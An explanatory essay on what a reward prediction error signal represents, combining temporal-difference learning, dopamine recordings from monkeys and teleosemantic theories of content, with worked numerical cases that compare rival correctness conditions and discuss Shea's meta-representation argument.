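# What a Reward Prediction Error Signal Represents: The Problem of Indeterminate Content

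## Reward prediction errors and the question of what a signal represents

A reward prediction error is a signal that tracks how much more or less reward a learning system receives than it predicted. The signal rises when there is more reward than predicted, falls when there is less, and stays at its resting level when the prediction was right. Computer scientists build such signals into programs that learn by trial and error, an approach called reinforcement learning. Neuroscientists have recorded very similar signals in monkeys, in brain cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine. The signal is simple to compute, but what it represents is a question for the philosophy of mind, where theories of content try to explain how a physical state, such as a burst of nerve impulses or a number in a computer's memory, can be about something.

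### Computing the error

Reward, written r, is a single number for the immediate payoff that a learning system receives at one moment. In a program, the designer decides what earns reward, such as a point for winning a game. Animals have no designer to set these numbers for them. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the field for philosophers, Haas points out that an animal receives tastes and warmth from the world, which its mind must somehow turn into quantities of reward, and that researchers still disagree about how this happens.

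Value, written V, covers the longer run. It is the system's estimate of all the reward to come from its present state (its situation, as far as the system can register it), with later reward counting for less. Haas's example is coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, yet grinding has a high value because it leads to the cup. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast later reward loses weight. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and as 0.81 if it comes two steps later. In symbols, V(s) is an estimate of the average size of

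r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward on the next step out of state s, r₂ the reward on the step after that, and so on.

How could a learner find out that such an estimate is wrong? Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, a review that joined this theory to recordings from monkeys, describe the difficulty. To check a prediction of all future reward, an animal would have to wait until all of it had arrived, and remember in the meantime which predictions needed correcting. The way round this is to notice that the sum above has a smaller copy of itself inside. All the reward to come from s is the next reward plus γ times all the reward to come from the following state, s′. So if the estimates are right, V(s) should equal r + γV(s′) on average, and the learner can compute any mismatch after a single step:

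δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the reward prediction error. The learner then uses it to correct the old estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how large a correction each error makes. The method is called temporal-difference learning because it compares predictions made at successive times. Haas borrows an example from Richard Sutton, one of the method's inventors. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain for Saturday, and on Tuesday the forecast for Saturday drops to 60%. The forecaster should already revise Monday's forecast downward, without waiting for Saturday.

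In a simple example, a light comes on, the learner waits one step, and then it receives a drop of juice worth 1. All values start at zero, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. On the first trial there is no error until the juice arrives, when δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the update raises the value of the waiting step to 0.5. On the second trial, the move from the light to the waiting step produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. After many trials the waiting step has a value of 1 and the light a value of 0.9, so neither the move to the waiting step nor the juice produces an error. The light's onset still does if the learner cannot predict when it will come, because the value of the period before it stays near zero. The error at onset is then about 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81. If the juice fails to come, δ at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

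Many programs are actor-critic learners, in which a critic estimates value and an actor chooses what to do. The critic computes δ from the incoming reward, its new estimate and its old one. Both parts then use δ, but in different ways. The critic's learning rule corrects the estimates and so drives δ toward zero. The actor's learning rule makes an action more likely if a positive δ followed it and less likely if a negative one did. Having two uses for the same signal is awkward for any theory that derives a signal's content from its use.

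### The recordings from monkeys

Psychologists had reason to suspect that errors drive learning before anyone had observed an error signal in a brain. If food always follows a light, a rat learns to expect food when the light comes on. If the experimenter then adds a sound to the light and keeps giving the food, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The usual explanation of this effect, called blocking, is that the light already predicted the food in full, so there was no error to drive learning about the sound.

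Schultz and colleagues describe recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. The paper shows recordings from the same neuron in three conditions.

- Before the monkey had learned the task, nothing predicted the juice. The neuron fired a short burst just after the juice arrived.
- After several days of training, the light predicted the juice. The neuron now fired its burst when the light came on, and the juice, though it arrived as usual, caused no response.
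- On some trials after training the monkey made a mistake and got no juice. The neuron's firing fell well below its resting rate at exactly the time when the juice would have come.

The drop in the third condition came more than a second after the light, with no stimulus in between to set it off. Something in the monkey's brain must have kept track of when the juice was due. The pattern is also the one in the worked example: an error of 1 at unexpected juice, an error at the light but none at the juice once the learner has caught up, and an error of −1 when the juice fails to come. (A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so the model adds a baseline to δ and treats firing below it as a negative error.)

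If the neurons simply registered juice, they would have kept responding to it after training, and if they registered the light, that would not explain the drop in firing. Schultz and colleagues conclude that the output of these cells is consistent with a prediction error in the form of a single number. They list what a brain would need to compute one: a measure of reward, a signal for the change in predicted reward from one moment to the next, a place to add the two, and a route by which the sum can reach the areas that make the predictions and alter them. They propose that dopamine neurons meet the first three requirements and that the cells' widespread connections make the fourth plausible.

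The paper reports that between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways. They responded alike to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice, but did not burst in the same way to a puff of air on the hand or a drop of saline in the mouth. They also responded to novel stimuli that made the monkey turn and look, at least for the first few presentations, although the equation has no term for novelty. When the experimenters delivered fully predicted juice half a second early or late, the neurons again responded to it with a burst, but their firing dipped at the usual time only when the juice was late. The simplest version of the model predicts a dip in both cases, so the brain's version of the rule must be at least somewhat more complicated.

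### Content, function and error

The content of a signal is what it represents. Philosophers usually specify content with a correctness condition, the condition under which the representation is true or accurate. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, describes a representation as dividing the possibilities into those that verify it and those that do not. For example, the thought that Elvis Presley once visited Paris is true if he did and false otherwise, and knowing this is enough to know the thought's content in the sense that matters here.

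A representation that has a correctness condition can misrepresent, which happens when that condition is not met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the case of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. An adequate theory of content has to count her belief as a mistake. A theory on which a mental state represents whatever causes it fails to do this. Since a small fox caused Joan's belief, the theory implies that her belief is about cats or small foxes, and is therefore true. The same reasoning applies to every apparent error, so the theory rules out misrepresentation altogether.

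Teleosemantic theories try to allow for error by appealing to function. The heart has the function of pumping blood, and a heart that cannot pump still has that function but fails to perform it. Most teleosemanticists explain functions by history. A part's selected function is the effect for which past selection kept or copied parts of that kind. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise did not help ancestral animals survive, so thumping is not a function of the heart. Several teleosemanticists also allow functions that come from learning within a single life, and in everyday talk a designer's intentions give a computer's trackpad its function. But relying on intentions here is risky, because they already have content, which is what the theory is meant to explain.

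Papineau's main example is the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in Kenya. The monkeys have separate calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they respond by running into trees, looking up or looking down, respectively. The monkey that calls is the producer of the signal, and the monkeys that respond are its consumers. On Papineau's account, the consumers' behaviour determines what the signal represents. If a consumer responds to a signal R with behaviour B, and the purpose of doing so is some end E, then R represents the condition C under which B will bring about E. Looking up helps a monkey survive when an eagle is overhead, so the call that prompts it to look up means "eagle". The producer and the consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its movements.

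It follows that a signal can be wrong most of the time. Papineau suggests imagining that vervets give the eagle call at every fast-moving cloud and low aeroplane, so that most calls are false alarms. A needless glance upward does little harm, whereas missing an eagle may be fatal, so selection could easily favour callers that often raise false alarms. The call would still mean "eagle", because only the occasions with real eagles contributed to its survival as a signal. Similarly, the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, even though nearly all die without doing so. On this theory, counting how often a signal occurs with a given condition will therefore not reveal its content, which depends on the occasions that led selection to preserve the signal.

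Some theorists in the family give the consumer less weight and ask what the producer was selected to respond to. This choice matters in the example philosophers have debated most.

### The frog

A frog snaps its tongue at small dark things that move past its eyes. In a pond these are mostly flies, but the frog will also snap at a small dark pellet, which gives it no food. The same state in the frog's visual system triggers the snap in both cases. If that state represents whatever triggers it, its content is "fly or pellet" and the frog has made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem, the difficulty of saying why a signal means A and not "A or B". One proposed solution appeals to function, since frogs evolved to catch flies and not pellets. Jerry Fodor, a critic of teleosemantics, replied that if flies and small dark moving things went together in the ponds where frogs evolved, snapping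 at either was equally useful, and the mechanism can equally well be described as a detector of either. The standard answer is that selection favours a part for the properties that causally contributed to its usefulness, as the heart was selected for pumping and not for thumping. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* shows why this does not settle the frog's case. Responding to something small, dark and moving helped the frog get fed, and so did the nourishment in what it swallowed. Ruth Millikan, who focuses on the systems that use the state, concludes that it represents frog food, so the frog misrepresents the pellet. Karen Neander, who focuses on the systems that produce the state, concludes that it represents something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eye is not sensitive to nutrition and selection cannot have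 favoured a sensitivity that frogs never had. On her view the frog represents the pellet correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to deal with the problem since Fodor pressed it in 1990.

Even when a frog snaps at a fly and not a pellet, it is unclear what its internal state represents. The fly reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, the retina's cells fire, and this leads to the state that triggers the snap. Every link in this chain was present each time an ancestral frog caught a fly by sight, so we need a reason to say that the state represents the fly rather than the light or the retinal image. This is the distal-content problem, the difficulty of saying which link in the causal chain a signal represents. It would remain even if frogs had never met anything small and dark that was not a fly.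 A follower of Millikan can reply that flies feed frogs and retinal images do not. That explains why the content includes food, but it is less clear that it excludes the other links, because a frog cannot catch a fly by sight unless the fly reflects light into its eye. When a person sees a chair across the room, the right answer seems obvious, since people walk over to chairs and sit on them, not on patterns of light. It is harder to find a principle that gives this answer and to work out what it implies for a state deep inside a brain.

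### The same question about δ

δ is a state of that kind, and Schultz and colleagues do not settle on one description of it. In the course of a few pages they treat the dopamine signal as reflecting changes or errors in predictions, as coding the gap between the reward received and the reward predicted, as detecting the "goodness" of events relative to what the animal had learned to predict, and as an evaluation of the action just taken. For their purposes the differences hardly matter. For a theory of content they matter a great deal, because these descriptions do not all have the same correctness condition. Both of the frog's problems come back as well. In the early trials with the lever, juice arrived, prospects improved and a prediction turned out wrong, all at the same moment. And between the juice in the monkey's mouth and the burst in its midbrain lies a chain of nerve signals, any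 of which might have a claim to be what the burst is about.

The equation δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) defines δ exactly, but it doesn't settle what the signal represents. Suppose that, after training, someone empties the juice reservoir while the monkey is not looking. When the light comes on, δ is about 0.81, just as before, and the machinery that computes it has worked perfectly. At least two readings of the signal fit this equation and this value. If the signal represents that more juice is on the way than there was reason to expect a moment ago, it is false, because no juice is coming. If it represents that the monkey's own estimate of future reward has just gone up, it is true.

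The equation describes how to compute the signal from other quantities inside the system, but not what those quantities are about. The letters r and V are labels that a theorist chose. The weather forecaster who goes from 90% to 60% performs much the same subtraction, and the resulting −30 points could concern Saturday's rain, Monday's forecast or the change between two forecasts. Similarly, someone who knew every connection in the frog's eye could predict each snap, but could not tell from that alone whether the signal represents a fly or a small dark thing. Deciding requires further facts about what the signal is for, and about which condition it varies with when conditions that usually occur together are separated. The philosopher Nicholas Shea uses facts of the first kind to argue that a prediction error is about another representation. Neuroscientists have since gathered facts of the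 second kind by varying reward, value and change in value separately.

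## Writing out the rival contents and finding cases that separate them

The claim that dopamine signals reward is too vague to be true or false of any particular burst. Bursts and dips vary in size, so a candidate content must state, for every size x, the condition under which a signal of size x is true. One can then take a case, calculate δ from the equation, and check whether the condition for a signal of that size holds.

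A case counts against a candidate content when the candidate is false but the signal still does its job. A single false signal is not enough, since vervets could give many false eagle calls without changing what the call means. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) gives a teleosemantic test based on success, in which a signal's truth condition is the state of the world that explains why a receiver does better by relying on the signal than by ignoring it. So if a learner does well by using δ when a proposed condition does not hold, that condition cannot explain the success on those occasions.

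### The candidates as correctness conditions

Let W(s) be the discounted reward that actually follows state s on average, given how the world is arranged and how the system behaves. V(s) is the system's estimate of W(s). *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) likewise distinguishes the true value of a way of behaving, which is a fact about the agent and its surroundings, from the agent's stored estimate of that value. V(s) and W(s) can differ, and some of the candidate contents differ only in which of the two they refer to.

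Suppose the system moves from state s to state s′, receives r on the way, and produces a signal of size x. The candidates are:

- **(a) Reward.** The signal is true if a reward of size x has just arrived: r = x.
- **(b) Value.** The signal is true if the state the system has just entered has value x: V(s′) = x.
- **(c) Change in expected reward.** The signal is true if expected reward, counted from a moment ago, has risen by x. On the *world reading* this means the true expectation: r + γW(s′) − W(s) = x. On the *estimate reading* it means the system's own expectation: r + γV(s′) − V(s) = x.
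- **(d) Mismatch.** The signal is true if the feedback exceeds the earlier prediction by x. The prediction is V(s) and the feedback is r + γV(s′).
- **(e) Kind of thing.** A signal above the resting level is true if juice is present, and a signal at or below the resting level is true if juice is absent.

Candidate (c) includes the reward that has just arrived as well as the reward still to come. Leaving out the reward that has just arrived would be closer to the words "expected future reward", but the candidate would then fail when a reward is fully expected. When an animal drinks juice that it fully expected, the reward still to come drops from 1 to 0, yet δ is 0 because the juice offsets the drop.

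Candidate (e) assigns no role to the size of the signal. Letting x stand for the amount of juice wouldn't work, because the signal can be negative and an amount of juice can't.

The estimate reading of (c) and candidate (d) use the same arithmetic but group the terms differently. On this reading, (c) is about a rise in what the system expects, while (d) is about a gap between an earlier prediction and what followed. No values of r, V and γ can make one true and the other false.

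### Seven cases

This example leaves out the waiting step from the earlier one with the light. A cue comes on at unpredictable times, and one step later the animal gets juice worth 1. The discount factor is 0.9. After long training, V(cue) equals the true expectation W(cue), which is 1. Cues are rare enough that we can treat V and W as 0 before a cue, and both are 0 again after the juice.

1. The cue comes on. δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = +0.9.
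2. The juice follows the cue as usual. δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.
3. The cue comes on but the tube sticks, just this once, and no juice arrives. At the moment when it was due, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.
4. Juice arrives with no cue before it. δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = +1.
5. Under a different arrangement, juice follows half the cues at random. The animal has learned this, so V(cue) and W(cue) are both 0.5. When juice comes, δ = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = +0.5. When it doesn't, δ = 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.
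6. Under the original arrangement, the experimenter stops supplying juice for good. The animal has not yet had a chance to learn this, so V(cue) is still 1 although W(cue) is now 0. The next cue produces δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = +0.9.
7. With no cue before it, the animal gets a sweetener without calories, and its brain treats the sweetener just as it treats juice, as r = 1. δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = +1.

The table marks each candidate true (T) or false (F) at the moment of the signal. The truth values in the fifth row apply to both outcomes.

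| Case | δ | (a) Reward | (b) Value | (c) World reading | (c) Estimate reading | (d) Mismatch | (e) Juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cue | +0.9 | F | F | T | T | T | F |
| 2. Predicted juice | 0 | F | T | T | T | T | F |
| 3. Juice omitted once | −1 | F | F | T | T | T | T |
| 4. Unpredicted juice | +1 | T | F | T | T | T | T |
| 5. Juice on half the trials | +0.5 or −0.5 | F | F | T | T | T | T |
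| 6. Cue after juice has stopped for good | +0.9 | F | F | F | T | T | F |
| 7. Unpredicted sweetener | +1 | T | F | T | T | T | F |

Neuroscientists already use cases 1 to 4 as tests. *Dialogues on prediction errors* (Niv and Schoenbaum 2008) calls the pattern in cases 2 to 4, familiar from the monkey recordings, the "fingerprint" of a reward prediction error. To show that it is a temporal-difference error, an experimenter must also find a response to an unexpected cue that predicts reward. Both readings of (c) pass all four tests, and so does (d). So even if a neuron shows the complete fingerprint, its firing could represent the animal's prospects, the animal's estimate of them, or a mismatch.

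The sweetener row depends on what counts as reward. The table counts whatever scalar payoff the system receives, so the sweetener delivers a reward of 1. If reward has to be nourishing, (a) and the world reading of (c) become false in that row. Choosing between these definitions is part of the distal-content problem. How much the animal values a reward does seem to matter for dopamine. Schultz (2013), in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, concludes that when rewards are delayed, the signal follows their subjective value to the animal and not their physical size.

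### Why reward and value fail

If the reward candidate is right, the signal represents how much reward has arrived. But it would then be false at the cue, at predicted juice and at omission. At predicted juice, for example, it would represent that no reward had arrived while the animal was drinking. Yet the signal is working properly in all three cases. The response at the cue would let the animal learn about something that came still earlier, such as the experimenter's footsteps, and the lack of a response to predicted juice keeps a correct estimate unchanged.

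This candidate fits the signal only when γV(s′) = V(s), because the other terms in the equation then cancel and δ equals r. Unexpected juice meets this condition because the animal expected nothing before it and expects nothing after. An experimenter who gave animals only unpredicted juice, in various amounts, would find that the signal always matched the amount of reward.

Even this match depends on a convention. In the discounted formula that Niv and Schoenbaum give, γ multiplies the new reward as well as the new prediction, so unpredicted juice worth 1 produces an error of 0.9. Then (a) is false even for unpredicted juice, unless one rescales it, and the other candidates would need matching changes. So a correctness condition that mentions an exact size must also specify the formula used to calculate it.

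The value candidate does worse. It is true only at predicted juice, and only by luck, because the error and the value of the state after the juice both happen to be 0. It fails narrowly at the cue, where the signal is 0.9 and the value is 1. A more generous version, r + γV(s′), counts everything the new situation offers, as seen from a moment ago. This version is true at the cue, at unpredicted juice, at the sweetener and at the cue after juice has stopped. But it doesn't subtract V(s), so it is false whenever the animal expected anything. It requires a signal of 1 at predicted juice, where the actual signal is 0, and a signal of 0 at omission, where the actual signal is −1.

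Timing also separates value from the error. In Niv and Schoenbaum's example, a drinker sees a promising label on a bottle of wine. Value rises when she sees the label and stays high while she looks for the corkscrew, until she drinks. The error occurs only briefly, at the label, because nothing new happens between the label and the glass. Similarly, in the earlier example with the light, the waiting step had a value of 1, but the move into it produced no error. The signal does not stay high through the whole wait, as it would have to if its content were value.

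These results rule out (a) and (b) as readings of δ in general, but other states in the brain could still represent reward or value. Computing δ requires r and V as inputs, so any system that computes it must contain states that carry them. Under a theory of content, those states may well have the contents that δ lacks.

### Why juice is the wrong sort of content for a single number

The content "juice is present" is false when a cue triggers the signal before any juice has come, and false again when predicted juice arrives and the signal stays at rest. "Juice is on its way" would fit the cue case better but the unpredicted juice case worse, because there the juice has already come and no more will follow.

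An example from Niv and Schoenbaum shows a more basic problem, that the equation tracks how good an outcome is but not which outcome it is. Someone has learned that a wine label leads to dark red liquid in a glass and then to good wine. Separately, she has learned that cold, frothy, pale liquid leads to good beer, which she likes exactly as much. One day the wine label leads to the pale liquid and then to beer. She would certainly notice the change, but the pale liquid predicts as much reward as the red liquid did, with the same delay, so δ is 0 throughout.

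A learner can predict *what* will happen by using the same kind of rule with a different input. Carvalho and colleagues describe the successor representation, which stores, for each state, the expected number of future visits to every other state, with later visits counting for less. Its error replaces r with a term that is 1 if the system has just entered the state in question and 0 otherwise. In the wine and beer case, ignoring discounting, the error for "red liquid" would be −1 and the error for "pale liquid" would be +1. Such a system needs a separate error for every state it tracks, whereas δ is a single number.

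That rules out (e) for the δ in the equation, but perhaps not for dopamine. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues found that dopamine release in two parts of the rat striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, also correlated with errors in predicting cues that had no value (*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, 2025). If that is right, dopamine may carry information that δ does not.

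### The world's prospects and the system's estimate of them

The two readings of (c) differ when juice has stopped for good, as they did in the case of the emptied juice reservoir. The +0.9 signal at the cue is false on the world reading and true on the estimate reading.

It is easy to work out how far the signal will be from the truth on the world reading. Let e(s) = V(s) − W(s) be the amount by which the system overestimates a state. Subtracting the true change in expected reward from δ leaves

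γe(s′) − e(s)

so the reward r drops out and only the mistakes in the estimates remain. When juice has stopped, the animal overestimates the cue by 1 and the period before it by 0, and the signal is too high by 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the estimates are all correct, the signal is true on the world reading however surprising the event is. This is why the world reading survives omission and juice on half the trials.

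The same formula causes a problem at the start of training. Suppose juice follows every cue, but the animal has not learned this yet, so W(cue) is already 1 and V(cue) is still 0. When the first juice arrives, δ is 1 + 0 − 0 = +1. The true change in expected reward is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, since juice was bound to come once the cue had come on. On the world reading, then, the burst that drives learning about the cue is false, and a signal that was always true would have stayed at 0 and produced no learning. A defender of the world reading could reply that the relevant expectation is the one the animal had *reason* to hold, given its experience so far. That would make the signal true at the first juice, but it would also make the signal true at the cue after juice has stopped, because past experience gave the animal good reason to expect more.

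The world reading also needs to specify which occasions to average over. Niv and Schoenbaum describe a drinker who is 99% sure of a superb wine when she sees the label, then notices that the cork is dry and crumbling and lowers her estimate to 30%. If the true expectation concerns this particular bottle, it was settled before she looked at the cork. If it concerns bottles with that label, and then bottles with that label and a bad cork, the expectation does fall. The stuck tube raises the same question. Averaged over all cues, including the rare one when the tube sticks, W(cue) is almost exactly 1, and the signal of −1 is true. Averaged over cues that come on when the tube is already stuck, W(cue) is 0, and both the burst at the cue and the later dip are false. Carvalho and colleagues' definition averages over everything that could follow a given state, weighted by its actual probability.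 That is precise once the states are specified, and for an animal it is natural to choose the states its brain can tell apart. The animal cannot tell a stuck tube from a clear one, which is why the table marks the omission case as true.

On the estimate reading, the signal is true in all seven cases. This reading's correctness condition is the equation that defines δ, so the signal meets it whenever the brain or program subtracts correctly and passes on the result. The signal can be true even when the estimates are wildly wrong, because it represents only how they have changed.

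On the estimate reading, the signal can be false if something goes wrong in computing or sending it. Niv and Schoenbaum note that dopamine neurons at rest fire only 3 to 8 times a second, which leaves them little room to signal the size of a bad surprise by firing less. If a moderate disappointment already silences a cell, a much greater one can't silence it further, and the signal will understate the fall in the estimate. (They also mention data suggesting that the length of the silence may make up for this.) Random firing would also cause errors. But the animal that expects juice from a disconnected tube is making a more familiar kind of mistake, and on this reading its error signal has no part in that mistake.

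Whether this is an objection depends on what a theory of content is for. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that theories that derive content from an agent's evolutionary or learning history face a persistent tension between giving determinate contents and allowing for misrepresentation. The estimate reading gives the signal a determinate condition but allows very little misrepresentation. That alone is not enough reason to reject it, since a well-built fuel gauge is also seldom wrong. But the gauge can be wrong about something outside itself, such as how much fuel is in the tank. A signal that can be wrong only about the system's own arithmetic begins to look like a step in a calculation, and we would need a reason to credit it with content at all.

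### Mismatch and mistake

Candidate (d) comes from Shea's *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2012). A 2014 blog post about the paper, with the same title, quotes his formulation. The agent represents the reward that an action will bring on average, and the content of the error signal is that this representation differs from the current feedback, and by how much. The signal also has an imperative content, an instruction to revise the representation up or down in proportion. The table covers only the descriptive content, because an instruction isn't true or false.

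Whether there is an error at the cue depends on what counts as feedback. Shea works with a simplified model in which the reward for an action comes immediately, so the feedback is just r. An older learning rule from the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner also compares a prediction with the outcome alone, at the end of each trial. Neither produces an error at the cue, when no reward has come and the animal had predicted none. To cover the cue, feedback has to include the system's new estimate, discounted by one step. At the cue after juice has stopped, the feedback is then 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, all of it from an out-of-date estimate. The prediction really does fail to match the feedback, but that feedback is partly another prediction.

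"The prediction differs from the feedback by x" is also easy to confuse with "the prediction was wrong by x". When juice follows half the cues, the animal's estimate of 0.5 is exactly right, but each trial brings either 1 or 0, so the prediction still differs from the feedback by 0.5 every time. Carvalho and colleagues show more generally that when the estimate is exact, the error is zero *on average*, though it need not be zero on any single trial. Over many trials the errors of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel, and the estimate moves slightly up and down around the right figure.

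The stronger condition, W(s) − V(s) = x, would make the signal false in every row of the table except predicted juice. Before an unpredictable cue, the animal is right to expect next to nothing, so W(s) − V(s) is about 0, but the signal is +0.9. The condition is met at the start of training. When the first juice follows the cue, V(cue) is 0 and should be 1, and the signal is +1. So a signal with this content would be true at first but nearly always false once the animal had learned.

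Shea's formulation gives only the weaker condition. The blog post paraphrases it as the signal showing whether the expectation was correct, too low or too high, which suggests the stronger one. Pain and Mann describe prediction errors in perception both as the size of the difference between a prediction and the sensory input and as the amount by which the prediction was in error. These descriptions are equivalent for a prediction of one particular input, because that prediction is wrong if a different input arrives. But value is an estimate of an average, and a single outcome that differs from the estimate does not show that the estimate was wrong.

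So the numbers support (d) and the estimate reading of (c) equally. Choosing between them, or defending a reading about the world against both, requires an argument about what the signal is for.

### Common slips

The most common slip is to confuse reward with value. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) correctly defines value as a discounted sum over future steps, but also glosses it as "expected reward", which a careless reader could take to mean the reward expected on the next step. The two are equal in the cue example, where all the reward comes on the next step, but in the example with the waiting step, the reward expected on the next step is 0 at the light and the value is 0.9. In the equation, r is still 0 at the cue and the whole response there comes from the change in value, though it is just as easy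 to conclude from the burst that the cue has become a reward.

People also infer content from correlation too quickly. Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010), in *Testing the Reward Prediction Error Hypothesis with an Axiomatic Model*, point out that brain areas that neuroimaging identifies may encode reward prediction errors or may only have activity that correlates with a model's predictions. Niv and Schoenbaum note that activity in the striatum closely follows prediction errors in brain scans, but that scans measure changes in blood oxygen, which seem to reflect the input an area receives and processes more than the output its cells send. Recordings from single neurons in the ventral striatum suggest that those cells signal the value of rewards and cues. The scans also show a *positive* response in the striatum to unexpected unpleasant outcomes, but recordings from dopamine neurons do not.

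Better recordings would not fully solve this problem. When unpredicted juice arrives in different amounts, δ correlates perfectly with the reward, the change in the estimate, the mismatch, and the amount of juice in the mouth. An experimenter can break some of these correlations by adding a cue or swapping the drink. But δ correlates with the change in the system's own estimate by definition, so no experiment can break that correlation in a system that computes δ correctly. If the strongest correlation always determined the content, we would have to accept the estimate reading without examining what the signal does.

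People can also mistake a modeller's label for a correctness condition. The name "reward prediction error" is used for more than one quantity, though it sounds like a statement of candidate (d). Subramanian and colleagues first define it as the total reward that actually follows a state minus the state's value, and later give the temporal-difference error as its most common form. The two formulas give different results at the cue after juice has stopped. The total reward that follows is 0 and the earlier value was 0, so the first formula gives 0, while the second gives +0.9. A signal that matched the first formula would be about how things turn out, and a system could compute it only after the outcome.

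The word "reward" in the label also doesn't establish that the signal is about reward. According to the blog post on Shea's paper, nothing in the algorithm itself makes it about reward; that depends on how someone, or evolution, has connected it to the world and to the rest of the system. If r instead marks visits to a particular place, the same rule learns to predict those visits. If an engineer connected the input to a thermometer without renaming the variable, the program's "reward prediction error" would follow the temperature.

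## Deciding whether the signal is about a prediction or about the world

If a dopamine burst is about the animal's own prediction, it is a meta-representation, meaning a representation of a representation. Many researchers regard meta-representation as an advanced ability. Shea notes in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* that there is substantial evidence of it in dolphins and some primates, but that claims about any other species remain highly controversial. His conclusion would extend meta-representation to every animal with a reward prediction error signal, including rodents and perhaps insects.

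### Shea's argument

The argument begins with a sufficient condition. A state is a meta-representation if its correctness condition, or for an instruction the condition under which it counts as carried out, concerns the content of another representation. Concerning some other property of that representation isn't enough. The blog post about Shea's paper, also called *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, illustrates this with a price tag. Someone who says the price is more than they planned to spend is talking about the tag's content, while someone who says a dot-matrix printer produced the tag is talking only about how it was made.

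Pain and Mann also describe a simplified actor-critic model with immediate payoffs. The system stores an estimate of the payoff for each available action and chooses actions in proportion to these estimates. After each payoff, it uses the usual rule to correct the estimate for the action it took, with δ equal to r minus that estimate.

Suppose there are two levers, with stored estimates of 2 for the left and 1 for the right, and α is 0.5. The system pulls the left lever two thirds of the time. On one pull, the left lever gives a reward of 1, so δ = 1 − 2 = −1, and the estimate for that lever falls from 2 to 1.5. The system will now pull the left lever 60% of the time.

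Shea then assigns contents to the parts of the model. The stored estimate is a first-order representation because it represents how much reward the action brings on average, which is a fact about the world. The error signal has the indicative and imperative contents already described. In the example, the indicative content is that the estimate exceeds the feedback by 1, and the imperative content is to lower the estimate in proportion. Millikan calls states with both kinds of content "pushmi-pullyu" representations. Her standard example is the honeybee's dance, which represents where nectar is and directs other bees to fly there.

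Either content alone would meet the condition for meta-representation, because we can't specify how far the estimate differs from the feedback, or what would count as lowering the estimate, without mentioning how much reward the estimate represents. Anyone who denies that the signal is meta-representational therefore has to reinterpret both contents.

The last premise is empirical. Shea holds that dopamine neurons broadcast a signal of this kind, and calls the evidence "as strong a scientific consensus as a philosopher could possibly hope for". That consensus now looks less secure. The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* grants that considerable data fit the theory, but argues that recent experiments challenge it, including some on early learning and on the effects of manipulating dopamine. If the challenge succeeds, Shea's argument will no longer apply to dopamine,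 but it will still apply to any brain or program that computes δ and uses it in this way.

### Ways to deflate the argument

In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, Shea devotes a section to ways of interpreting the signal as representing less than he claims. He also discusses work by the philosophers Joëlle Proust and Peter Carruthers on metacognitive feelings, such as uncertainty, which seem to be about one's own thinking. A feeling of uncertainty might represent that one's judgement is unreliable, or only that the task is hard. Similarly, a prediction error signal might represent something about a prediction, or only something about the world.

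Shea's condition doesn't require concepts, so it can apply to rats and insects, which have no concept of a prediction. A frog's visual state can represent food although the frog has no concept of nutrition, and a state's correctness condition can likewise involve an estimate although the animal has no concept of one. Some people would still reject the conclusion because these animals lack the concept. Proust (2019) describes how several developmental psychologists have resisted evidence of metacognition in animals because they take metacognition to mean reflecting on one's own mental processes, which requires concepts of mental states and of knowledge. Reserving the word "meta-representation" for this more demanding ability would not change the signal's correctness condition.

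A neuroscientist might instead propose that δ concerns the physical state that stores the estimate, such as the strength of a connection between neurons. The instruction would then be to weaken the connection, and δ would be like the remark about the dot-matrix printer. The difficulty is explaining why weakening the connection helps. In the lever example, it helps if the left lever yields less than 2 on average, because the system was pulling it too often. This explanation relates the connection's strength to the lever's reward, and that relation makes the strength an estimate.

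A third proposal, which is harder to answer, is that δ represents that this payoff was better or worse than the lever's *average* payoff. The average payoff is a fact about the lever, so the content would be about the world and not about any estimate.

### When the estimate is already right

If juice is worth 1 and follows half the cues, an estimate of 0.5 is exactly right, yet the payoff exceeds it by 0.5 whenever juice arrives. So δ cannot have the content "the estimate is too low", which would have been the clearest example of a meta-representation. But "this payoff exceeded the average by 0.5" and "this payoff exceeded the estimate by 0.5" are both true in this case, so it does not rule out the proposal that δ is about the world.

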